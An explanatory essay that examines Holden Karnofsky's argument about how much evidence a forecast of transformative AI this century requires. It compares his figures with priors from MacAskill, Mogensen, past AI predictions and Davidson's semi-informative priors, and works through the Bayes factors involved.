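# Holden Karnofsky on the burden of proof for forecasting transformative AI this century

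## What Karnofsky claimed and the reaction he was answering

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, posted on the blog Cold Takes on 17 August 2021, is about how much evidence people should demand before taking seriously a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world this century. Karnofsky wrote it for readers who find the idea wild and conclude that the arguments for it "had better be really good". He calls this a very reasonable first reaction and says it was his own, but he rejects it after looking at what could justify it. He thinks there are reasons, even before looking at the details of AI research, to expect that something this momentous is somewhat likely this century. He also thinks people should be quite open to disruptive, even revolutionary, change over several decades. On this view, a well-researched estimate can be credible even if it involves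 a lot of guesswork.

According to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky first co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities in global health and development with good evidence behind them, and later the funder Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive in 2021. In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that Open Philanthropy was by then making very large decisions about money and talent on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century of all time. The reasoning was in conversations and Google Docs that sceptics could not examine. His colleagues wrote up the main parts as technical reports, but most were too dense for lay readers, so Karnofsky wrote the "Most Important Century" series to present the whole argument readably in one place. The burden-of-proof post is the second of the series' four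 posts on when transformative AI might arrive.

Karnofsky leaves forecasting methods to later posts, where he relies most on "biological anchors", an estimate of when someone could afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do. In a supplement included in *The Most Important Century*, the single-document version of his Cold Takes series, he concedes that this method ignores factors almost certain to be significant. The burden of proof therefore has to come first, because a rough method can meet a modest burden but not an enormous one.

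### The terms

By "transformative AI" Karnofsky means AI powerful enough to bring the world into a new, qualitatively different future. The definition covers any AI with that effect, however it works. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gives the Industrial Revolution as the most recent event on this scale, after the emergence of humans and the Agricultural Revolution.

"Qualitatively different" is a loose test, so Karnofsky usually works with a narrower target, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA is AI, whether one system or several together, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Karnofsky expects PASTA to be transformative because the scarcity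 of human minds limits innovation. People could copy PASTA, unlike a good scientist, and the copies could work on cheaper and better ways of making more PASTA. Their ideas would lead to more researchers, who would then produce more ideas.

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before examining the detailed evidence for it. Karnofsky uses *burden of proof* to mean how much evidence it takes to get from the prior to the probability claimed. A *Bayes factor* expresses that amount as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains the rule for updating on evidence, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds are multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When a claim is compared only with its denial,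 this multiplier is the Bayes factor.

Suppose a birdwatcher thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a rare heron is on the local pond today, which is odds of 1 to 99. A friend then reports seeing it. The birdwatcher judges that the friend is 33 times as likely to report a heron when one is there as when none is. The odds become 33 to 99, or 1 to 3, and the probability rises from 1% to 25%. The report is strong evidence, but the heron is still probably not there. An even chance would have required a Bayes factor of 99 instead of 33.

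The same rule run backwards gives the size of a burden. If *p* is the prior and *q* is the probability someone wants to defend, the evidence has to supply a Bayes factor of

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

Raising a claim's probability from a prior of 1 in 10 to two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1, takes evidence strong enough to multiply its odds by 18. From a prior of 1 in 1,000 the factor is about 2,000, and from 1 in a million it is about 2 million. The strength of evidence needed therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the post is mostly an argument about which prior is sensible. Karnofsky does not do this arithmetic. He mostly describes the burden in words such as "enormous" and "massive", so it is hard to tell from the post alone how large a burden he would accept.

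### The forecasts

Karnofsky defends three probabilities for transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

He does not present these figures as precise. In the same supplement he gives the ranges of opinion he could sympathise with: 10% to 50% for 2036, 25% to 75% for 2060, and one third to 80–90% for 2100. He repeated the lower limit for the century in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), saying he did not see how anyone gets below about one third. He is therefore mainly concerned with disagreement from people whose figure is a few percent or less, rather than from someone at 40%.

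In the supplement, Karnofsky also applies the burden of proof to his own forecast. He says he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics he would translate into a probability of 60–65%. Here he accepts a burden that he calls "significant though not overwhelming", and lowers the figure to 50%. This reduces the odds by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.9, which is very small next to the factors in the previous paragraphs. He also applies the discount at the end of his reasoning, whereas the Bayesian rule would have him start from a prior and work up. Readers who think the claim deserves real suspicion will find this adjustment inadequate and will have to look to the arguments about the prior instead.

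Karnofsky makes two further claims that build on his forecast for 2100. If transformative AI arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that people in their present form will soon stop being the main influence on world events. Digital people (conscious people who exist as software) or AI systems with their own objectives might be in charge instead. If people do lose their main influence, he sees at least a 50% chance that whoever or whatever is in charge will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts billions of years.

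Multiplying along the chain:

- Transformative AI by 2100: about 2/3.
- Humans no longer the main force soon afterwards: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%.
- A stable galaxy-wide civilisation as well: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

Karnofsky's 15–30% probability that this is the "most important century" comes from these last two products. The range gives separate estimates for two claims of different strength, rather than the uncertainty around a single estimate. The weaker claim, at about 30%, is that this is the most important century for humanity because it is people's best chance to shape whatever comes after them. The stronger claim, at about 15%, is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy because the values of a civilisation that lasts billions of years could get locked in now. Given the two thirds at the start, both products are closer to floors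 than to central estimates, because each conditional step is "at least" 50%.

The AI forecast could be true even if both "most important century" claims are false. Transformative AI could arrive in 2070 and leave people in charge, or something still more remarkable could happen in five billion years. Karnofsky grants the second possibility and says the general idea of the series would survive it. A reader can therefore reject the grander claims without rejecting the forecast. Suppose a reader is convinced that the chance of this being the most important century for the galaxy is no more than 1 in 1,000. If that reader keeps Karnofsky's two conditional steps, the chance of transformative AI this century has to fall to about 1 in 250. But the reader could instead keep his two-thirds estimate for transformative AI and decide that the conditional steps are far too generous. Those look like the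 weakest steps in the argument, since they concern what happens after an event nobody has seen.

### No field of experts to defer to

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no field of experts studied when transformative AI might arrive, so his claims neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one. Outsiders therefore couldn't defer to experts, as they can on most technical questions.

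*AI Timelines*, a later post in the series, describes the expertise such a field would need. Comparing AI models with brains takes knowledge of neuroscience as well as AI. Estimating the chance of a breakthrough from the effort so far is a probability problem, and judging whether the world economy could suddenly speed up is a question for growth economists and economic historians. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but Karnofsky thinks relying on them alone would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also doubts that the topic suits an academic discipline, since it is more like predicting an election than like political science.

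The nearest thing to expert opinion was a survey of AI researchers, whose answers implied about a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. These figures are close to Karnofsky's own but support them only weakly. A minority of respondents, asked slightly different questions, gave much later dates, and Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers were not thinking very hard. There was also no expert consensus, so not contradicting one was a low bar for his forecast to meet.

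Some readers will want to wait for a mature field, with hundreds or thousands of experts criticising one another, before acting on Karnofsky's claims. He shares many of the concerns behind that wish, including that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. His main reason for not waiting is that time may be short. He compares the situation to the start of a pandemic, when the best analyses already point to something big and institutions have no routine for handling it. He also argues that a hypothesis attracts serious critics only once some people take it seriously, so ignoring everything without a consensus would keep true ideas on the fringe along with false ones. This is a decent case for investigating the hypothesis and for some early action, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. Readers without experts to rely on still need a starting point for judging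 how likely it is.

### From "too wild" to a prior

Karnofsky guesses that when people call a claim too wild but can't point to a flaw in it, they are usually relying on a salient, perhaps oversimplified, way of looking at the matter. Seen that way, the claim looks very unlikely whatever the arguments for it.

His clearest example is the founder who says "My startup is going to be the next Google." A listener may know nothing about the product and still doubt it, because the vast majority of the huge number of startups never become anything like Google, including many whose founders were sure they would. That record gives the listener a low starting probability, or prior, and to raise it the founder has to show what makes this startup different from the others.

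The startup case is tidier than the AI case in one respect. Nearly everyone would agree that other startups are the right comparison. For transformative AI there are several comparisons, each relevant and each too simple, and they lead to priors that differ by orders of magnitude. Karnofsky works through four main ones:

- There have been a great many centuries, and most of them cannot be the most important.
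- People have been trying to build such AI for decades, and so far they have failed.
- The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would mean something much faster.
- Enthusiasts have overhyped AI before, so today's forecasts are probably more of the same.

These are alternative starting points, not separate pieces of evidence, so a sceptic has to decide how much weight each deserves and cannot multiply them together to get a tiny probability. In the email that Marginal Revolution printed, Karnofsky says that angles like these are "basically about rebutting" the idea of a giant burden of proof, while the positive case comes from biological anchors, surveys and growth trends. He also admits that he may have missed some source of the reaction, and that some people will have an intuition against the claim that does not reduce to anything else.

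Karnofsky discloses in the post that the reports behind the angles on research effort, economic growth and past hype were all Open Philanthropy analyses, and that he was its co-chief executive. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of some of this work. Karnofsky says economists reviewed the main growth report, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed the one on research effort. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but in his judgement none found that a report contradicted a clear consensus. The report on past AI forecasts had no such review. Neither did a second growth report, which extrapolates from long-run economic history, though much of its analysis reappears in the growth report that economists reviewed. Karnofsky describes the whole effort as an attempt to find out whether the hypothesis was wrong. However, Open Philanthropy was already directing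 money based on that hypothesis, so the published reviews are a better reason to trust the reports than his stated intention.

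## Whether grand claims about this century deserve special suspicion

Comparing this century with all the others gives by far the lowest of the priors, and Karnofsky says this argument is close to his own biggest source of past hesitation. People have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. Before considering anything specific to this century, the chance that it is the most important is therefore between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky also discusses a civilisation lasting billions of years, which would mean tens of millions of centuries and a prior below 1 in 10 million.

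His own figure is 15–30%, depending on the sense of "most important". These are the Bayes factors, rounded, that the evidence would have to supply:

| Prior | To reach 15% | To reach 20% | To reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 250 | 430 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | 4.3 million |

A factor of a few hundred is demanding but conceivable. It is hard to imagine any argument about the future that justifies a factor of 2.5 million.

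### MacAskill's version

*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (William MacAskill, 2020) develops the argument most carefully. Its title borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for our own time. MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential (say, the top million) of the astronomical number who will ever live. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it. He wants to know whether altruists who care about the far future should spend now or save. At a 5% return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so only unusually good opportunities would justify spending now.

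MacAskill sets his prior by treating each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Someone in Scotland with no evidence about how funny they are should put their chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, if there are a hundred trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, that chance could be 1 in a million trillion.

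People sometimes overcome such low priors easily. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards laid out believes the order in front of them. But if every suit runs from two to ace, they will suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because faulty reasoning is a ready alternative explanation. People notice events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to overrate it. He gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

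MacAskill then points out that raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the hinge of history are informal, mostly concern events that have not happened, and have had little deep criticism from outsiders, so he doesn't see how they could justify so large an update.

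### How far Karnofsky's reply gets

Karnofsky first points out that if humanity has billions of years ahead, everyone alive today is among the very first people, and it is much more plausible that an early century is the important one. Buck Shlegeris (2020) argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that if about 10% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, being in the most important century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, so most of the surprise comes from being early. Someone who can't accept surprises of that size should doubt that humanity has a long future, or suspect that we live in a simulation, before concluding that early centuries don't matter much.

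Karnofsky then narrows down which early centuries could matter most for launching a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. For most of humanity's existence there were few people and hardly any technology that built on itself. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old and has already produced programmable computers and space probes. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect the launch within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of happening within the next 100. Either way, an average century in the period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch.

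This is 10,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million, but no higher than the top of the sceptic's first range. Karnofsky concedes that it is still about 100 times too low for his claim. He adds that economic growth and scientific progress are concentrated in the last few centuries, and that AI research began only decades ago, but he doesn't quantify either point.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He agrees that living on a single planet, in a small civilisation, should move people a long way from the prior, and he thinks rapid growth is the strongest argument against his view. Growth near today's rate can't last 10,000 years, so anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, 10% is 1 in 1,000 per century, which is Karnofsky's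 figure. MacAskill objects that none of these considerations distinguishes the present from the next few thousand years.

Part of the gap between a burden of 10 million and one of a few hundred comes from when each writer counts the same evidence. Karnofsky counts our early place in history and fast growth before he considers AI, while MacAskill starts from a much lower probability and counts them as evidence that raises it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a prior that favours early people, which MacAskill rejected partly because it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives such as "funniest". The final probability should be the same either way, provided that nobody counts a consideration twice. But the choice affects how strong the arguments about AI seem to need to be. After everything MacAskill concedes, the remaining burden is closer to a few hundred than to 10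 million.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects to the prior itself. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars, whereas Parfit called this time decisive because survival is in doubt. If *N* is the unknown number of people still to live, in millions, the chance of being in the top million is the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average *N*.

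The same calculation works with centuries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there are 10 million centuries still to run, counting this one. The average is about 9 million, which suggests a prior of 1 in 9 million. But the average of the reciprocals is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1$$

or about 10%, because if no centuries follow, this one is the most important of those remaining by default. Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance of the current generation being the last raises the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure.

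The correction is huge, but it doesn't help Karnofsky much. Nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon, and his stronger claim is about a civilisation that lasts billions of years. If civilisation lasts that long, *N* is enormous and the prior stays low. Mogensen also leaves out the past because nobody can send resources back to it. A claim about the most important century of all time also compares this century with at least 500 past ones, so under the same sampling rule its prior can't exceed about 1 in 500.

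MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could have done nothing about the few threats to human survival that existed. Such a person would have done better to pass money on to us. Knowledge is still growing, so we should probably pass our money on too. Mogensen replies that the argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing, and that it requires people today to be more influential than everyone before them, which is unlikely under MacAskill's sampling rule. The argument is also more of a problem for spending money this year than for Karnofsky's claim. Shlegeris accepts that the year someone builds the first superintelligence will matter more than the present one, but still finds it plausible that both fall in the same crucial century.

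### Objections to the way Karnofsky argues

A reader of the post objected that Karnofsky treats "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this is the most important century" as the same claim. The reader argued that an AI revolution as big as the Industrial Revolution could be followed by several more of similar size before any galactic civilisation. Depending on how many followed, the chance of this being the most important century could fall by a factor of ten or even a hundred, with little effect on what people should do now. Karnofsky answered that he knows the claims differ and gives them separate probabilities. He discusses both because some sceptics argue that transformative AI would probably make this the most important century, which is very unlikely, so transformative AI must be unlikely too. Another reader defended the link between the claims, arguing that AI could speed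 things up so much that many of the later revolutions would also happen this century.

The complaint is a fair criticism of the post, but it makes Karnofsky's forecast easier to defend. The more revolutions there are still to come, the less the tiny prior for any given century counts against transformative AI. If the reader's factor of ten is right, the probability of the larger claim falls from 15% to 1.5%, and reaching 1.5% from a prior of 1 in 1,000 takes a Bayes factor of only about 15. The burden of proof for transformative AI alone, judged from the record of AI research, is even smaller.

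A harsher critic of the series says that Karnofsky never defines "importance". Without a measure, nobody can compare two centuries or show that this one is less important, and readers can agree with a vague claim when they would reject most of its precise versions. Defenders reply that Karnofsky was writing accessible blog posts, and that a critic should state the strongest version of the hypothesis and argue against that. I don't think this is a good answer, because nobody can estimate a Bayes factor for a claim this vague. Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky asks people to move from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5, and that someone who asks others to raise their odds by a factor of 2.5 million should be the one to set out the argument clearly. The criticism weakens the AI forecast less, since PASTA has a reasonably clear definition.

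The same critic says that Karnofsky lists signs of a special time, such as fast growth, without explaining why they would make transformative AI more likely. MacAskill offers a reason. If the future depends on how people handle particular inventions, they are more likely to reach one of them while they are inventing things quickly. Karnofsky thinks current growth can last at most about another 80 centuries. A reader who was certain that the key century falls in that period would start from about 1 in 80, and would need a factor of only about 14 to reach 15% or 34 to reach 30%. Hardly anyone should be certain of that, but the example shows that the signs can raise the probability substantially once someone explains what they are signs of.

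Karnofsky says people should be open to revolutionary change over several decades. The critic's last point is that uncertainty about a date means it could be later as well as earlier. This seems right to me, and it affects some of Karnofsky's numbers more than others. Someone who confidently expects transformative AI around 2300 should, on becoming less confident, raise their probability that it arrives by 2100, while someone whose best guess is 2060 should usually lower theirs. So Karnofsky's call for openness is a good reply to a reader who puts the probability at 1%, but it doesn't support his own estimate of two thirds.

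### Causes, prophecies and AI hype

Instead of counting centuries, sceptics can compare Karnofsky with other people who made similar claims. Many people have believed that their cause was hugely important, sometimes for the whole galaxy, and most of them must have been wrong. Karnofsky answers that the question is whether his claim has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it, and that anyone who has read this far into his series is well placed to judge. But readers who get that far are mostly those who have not yet rejected the argument. The economist Philip Trammell has described how this misleads people. If each sceptic drops out at a different step of a long argument, the remaining believers find each objection unconvincing and never notice how many people objected.

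Religious prophecy is a similar comparison. One commenter noted that sceptics often think of the many groups who expected an unseen force to sweep away society and replace it, and who were all deluded. Karnofsky agreed that this was close in spirit to the point about causes. The record of these groups is a good reason to give almost no weight to believers' sincerity or excitement, since the deluded groups had plenty of both. It is much weaker evidence about how often technology transforms society. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions both transformed society without anyone needing to prophesy them.

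Popular writers have the same argument about people's bias towards their own time. Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argues that assuming our small slice of history is special is a bad bet, especially when we have every psychological reason to overrate it. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that slices of equal length are not interchangeable, because about 20% of all progress so far, measured by proportional economic growth, has happened in deBoer's lifetime. This answers the idea that every past period had an equal claim to being special, but it doesn't show how much progress is still to come, and most of the competing centuries are in the future.

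The comparison with past AI forecasts is the easiest to check. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) went through several histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original sources. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest problems in science by 1978.

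Some of the best-known examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

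Muehlhauser found few experts who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. Senior researchers were already warning against overpromising, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel on that danger. He examined a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

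Karnofsky concludes that there was one period of excessive expectations, and that this isn't enough to impose a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today. I think that is about right, with two reservations. The people who were wrong included some of the field's founders, so expertise did little to prevent the mistake. Muehlhauser also describes his study as incomplete and unsystematic. He guesses that he could have been swept up in the early hype after fewer than 15 hours of study spent mostly with optimists, but probably not after more than 40, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. In the 1972 survey, about three in five respondents gave dates that turned out to be too early. That poor record is a good reason to push forecasts back, but it is hard to justify a Bayes factor in the hundreds on that basis.

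### Whether the suspicion is too general

Karnofsky's last complaint is that most of these rules are too general. Presumably some people will live in the most important century. If they rejected any claim that sounds wild, or that resembles the claims other people make about their own causes, they would reliably reach the wrong conclusion. He allows an exception for overwhelming evidence, but says we shouldn't assume such evidence will always be available when people need it.

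This argument works against someone who refuses to look at the evidence, but not against a sceptic who only asks for strong evidence. A lottery winner starts with the same tiny chance as everyone else, and is right to doubt the win until the numbers on the ticket match. A low prior misleads the winner only if there is no ticket to check. It also leads everyone who didn't win to the right answer, just as doubt about being in the most important century is correct in every century but one.

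How much evidence the sceptic asks for therefore matters. On MacAskill's scale, five or six independent trials that each just reached significance would supply a factor of roughly 180 to 430. People living in the most important century might be able to find evidence that strong. A factor of 2.5 million would take thirteen or fourteen such trials, and people probably couldn't find that much evidence about events still in their future, so a sceptic who insisted on it would dismiss them whether or not they were right. The lack of available evidence doesn't make the claim more probable, but it is a reason to act on lower probabilities when the stakes are high. MacAskill is not far from Karnofsky on this point. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 blog post that became his essay, he wrote that significant investment in the work that would matter most at the hinge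 of history might be justified whether the probability that we live at the hinge is 30% or just 0.1%.

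## What decades of AI research without success imply

AI became a research field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and decades of work since then have not produced AGI. Sceptics often treat that record as a reason to expect further failure. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) estimates how strong a reason it is. Tom Davidson, then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much research and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what probability of AGI this person could reasonably assign in 2021. His definition of AGI also requires that the software cost no more than the people it matches. Such software could do everything PASTA does, so his figures are, if anything, slightly low as a starting point for Karnofsky's forecast.

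### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any sunrises are observed. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

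For AGI the record consists of failures. If each year is a trial, there were 64 of them by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 was

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 0.80$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Because the rule's estimate starts far too high, it is still too high after 64 failures. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The 91% assumes one-year trials, and it becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Davidson compares using the rule to guessing that a month-old building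 will probably stand for about another month, when we know that most buildings last much longer.

### Davidson's version

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but makes four of Laplace's assumptions adjustable:

- The **first-trial probability** is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before anyone has tried. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of **virtual successes** controls how quickly failures lower that chance. If it starts at 1/100, then 100 failures bring it down to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.
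- The **start date** is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The **definition of a trial** can be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computing power.

With a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and one virtual success, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Most of the terms cancel when the chances of failure over the next *m* trials are multiplied together, so the chance of at least one success is

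$$1-\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, which implies an even chance of AGI within 299 years of the start of AI research. With *n* = 64 years without success and *m* = 16 more years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

In this calculation, the 64 failures lower the annual chance only slightly, from 1/300 to 1/364, because a run of 64 failures is unsurprising for something that was always likely to take centuries. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 4% therefore can't justify that estimate by the failures. They must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years.

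Updating the same calculation to the end of 2026, with 70 failed years and 10 remaining, gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. This figure is not Davidson's, and it counts calendar years only. Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% comes from having fewer years left. The chance by 2100 falls only from 18% to 17%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Everything depends heavily on the 1/300. Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes:

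| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
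| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he treats 1/300 as the conservative reading, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. He uses the second class to check that the method doesn't give every ambitious project a high chance of success, since that would imply far more transformative technologies each decade than have appeared.

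Technologies that transformed society are the most relevant reference class for Karnofsky's critics, because we can use them to quantify the "too wild" objection. If AGI is implausible because its effects would be so large, we can look at how often technologies with such large effects have appeared. Davidson assumes that two have, and that the chance of one appearing in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformative technology of any kind, so its first-trial probability should be below 1/130.

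A first-trial probability of 1/130 gives just under an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 29% chance by 2100. These figures are upper limits, and a sceptic can reasonably go lower, since a transformative technology need not be AGI. But even a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives 7% by 2100. This class's main weakness is that it has so few members. Davidson says there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

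### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He assumes the calendar-year figures suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, but AI research was growing at about 11%, judging by the number of published papers.

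A field growing 11% a year goes through about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year as one growing 4.3%. The 64 years of failure then count as roughly 159 years at 4.3% growth, and the next 16 as about 40. With these numbers, the formula gives about 8% by 2036, roughly double the earlier figure. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but when the first-trial probability is as low as 1/300, the extra chances matter more.

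Counting compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a system, raises the estimate further. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson estimated that this amount had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude since 1956, and he expected it to grow by another three to six by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion. To compare compute with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Research effort roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

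This gives about 10% by 2036. Davidson raises it to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to versions that count failures only from the point when developers could afford roughly brain-sized amounts of compute. Those versions therefore include few failures. The 15% is the most speculative of his three central estimates.

Davidson combines the definitions of a trial by giving each an initial weight of 30%, with the remaining 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduces the weight of any version under which AGI had a high chance of arriving before 2021. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Using more sceptical or more generous inputs gives a range of 1–18% for 2036 and 5–35% for 2100.

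He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then, so 4.6% is the better starting point today, though it still relies on his 2021 forecasts of how fast research and computing would grow.

### Starting the clock in ancient times

People have tried to save themselves work since civilisation began, so a sceptic could say that the search for AGI started in 5000 BC instead of 1956. If every year since then counts equally, there have been about 7,000 failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to around 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability.

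But the world made less progress toward AGI in a Bronze Age year than in a year of the 1990s. Davidson therefore weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which he measures by French income per person. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%. Karnofsky similarly argues that even if people have been implicitly trying for 10,000 years, a large share of all the research and computing will happen in the coming decades.

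### Are these figures "not much lower"?

Karnofsky says Davidson's probabilities are lower than his own "but not much lower", and concludes that the burden of proof isn't enormous. These are the Bayes factors needed to get from one set of figures to the other, using the central estimate of 13% for 2060 (range 3–25%) that Karnofsky takes from the report:

| Date | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's forecast | Factor from the central estimate | Factor from Davidson's low end |
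|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 | 11 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 7 | 32 |
| 2100 | 20% | 2/3 | 8 | 38 |

"Not much lower" understates the gap between the probabilities, since two thirds is more than three times 20%, but it holds up well as a claim about the burden of proof. On MacAskill's scale, a factor of 8 is a little less evidence than two independent trials would provide if each just reached statistical significance. Even the factor of 38 at the low end is far below the several hundred needed for the claim about the most important century. This estimate of the burden is the most useful number in the debate, because it applies to transformative AI alone and doesn't depend on how long civilisation will last.

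However, Karnofsky can't count all of his evidence towards that factor. Ajeya Cotra, another analyst at Open Philanthropy, developed his preferred forecasting method, biological anchors. Davidson took his projections of computing prices and an estimate of the computation that evolution performed from a draft of Cotra's report. Cheaper computing has therefore already raised the 20%, so using it again to get from 20% to two thirds would count part of it twice.

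### Objections to the method

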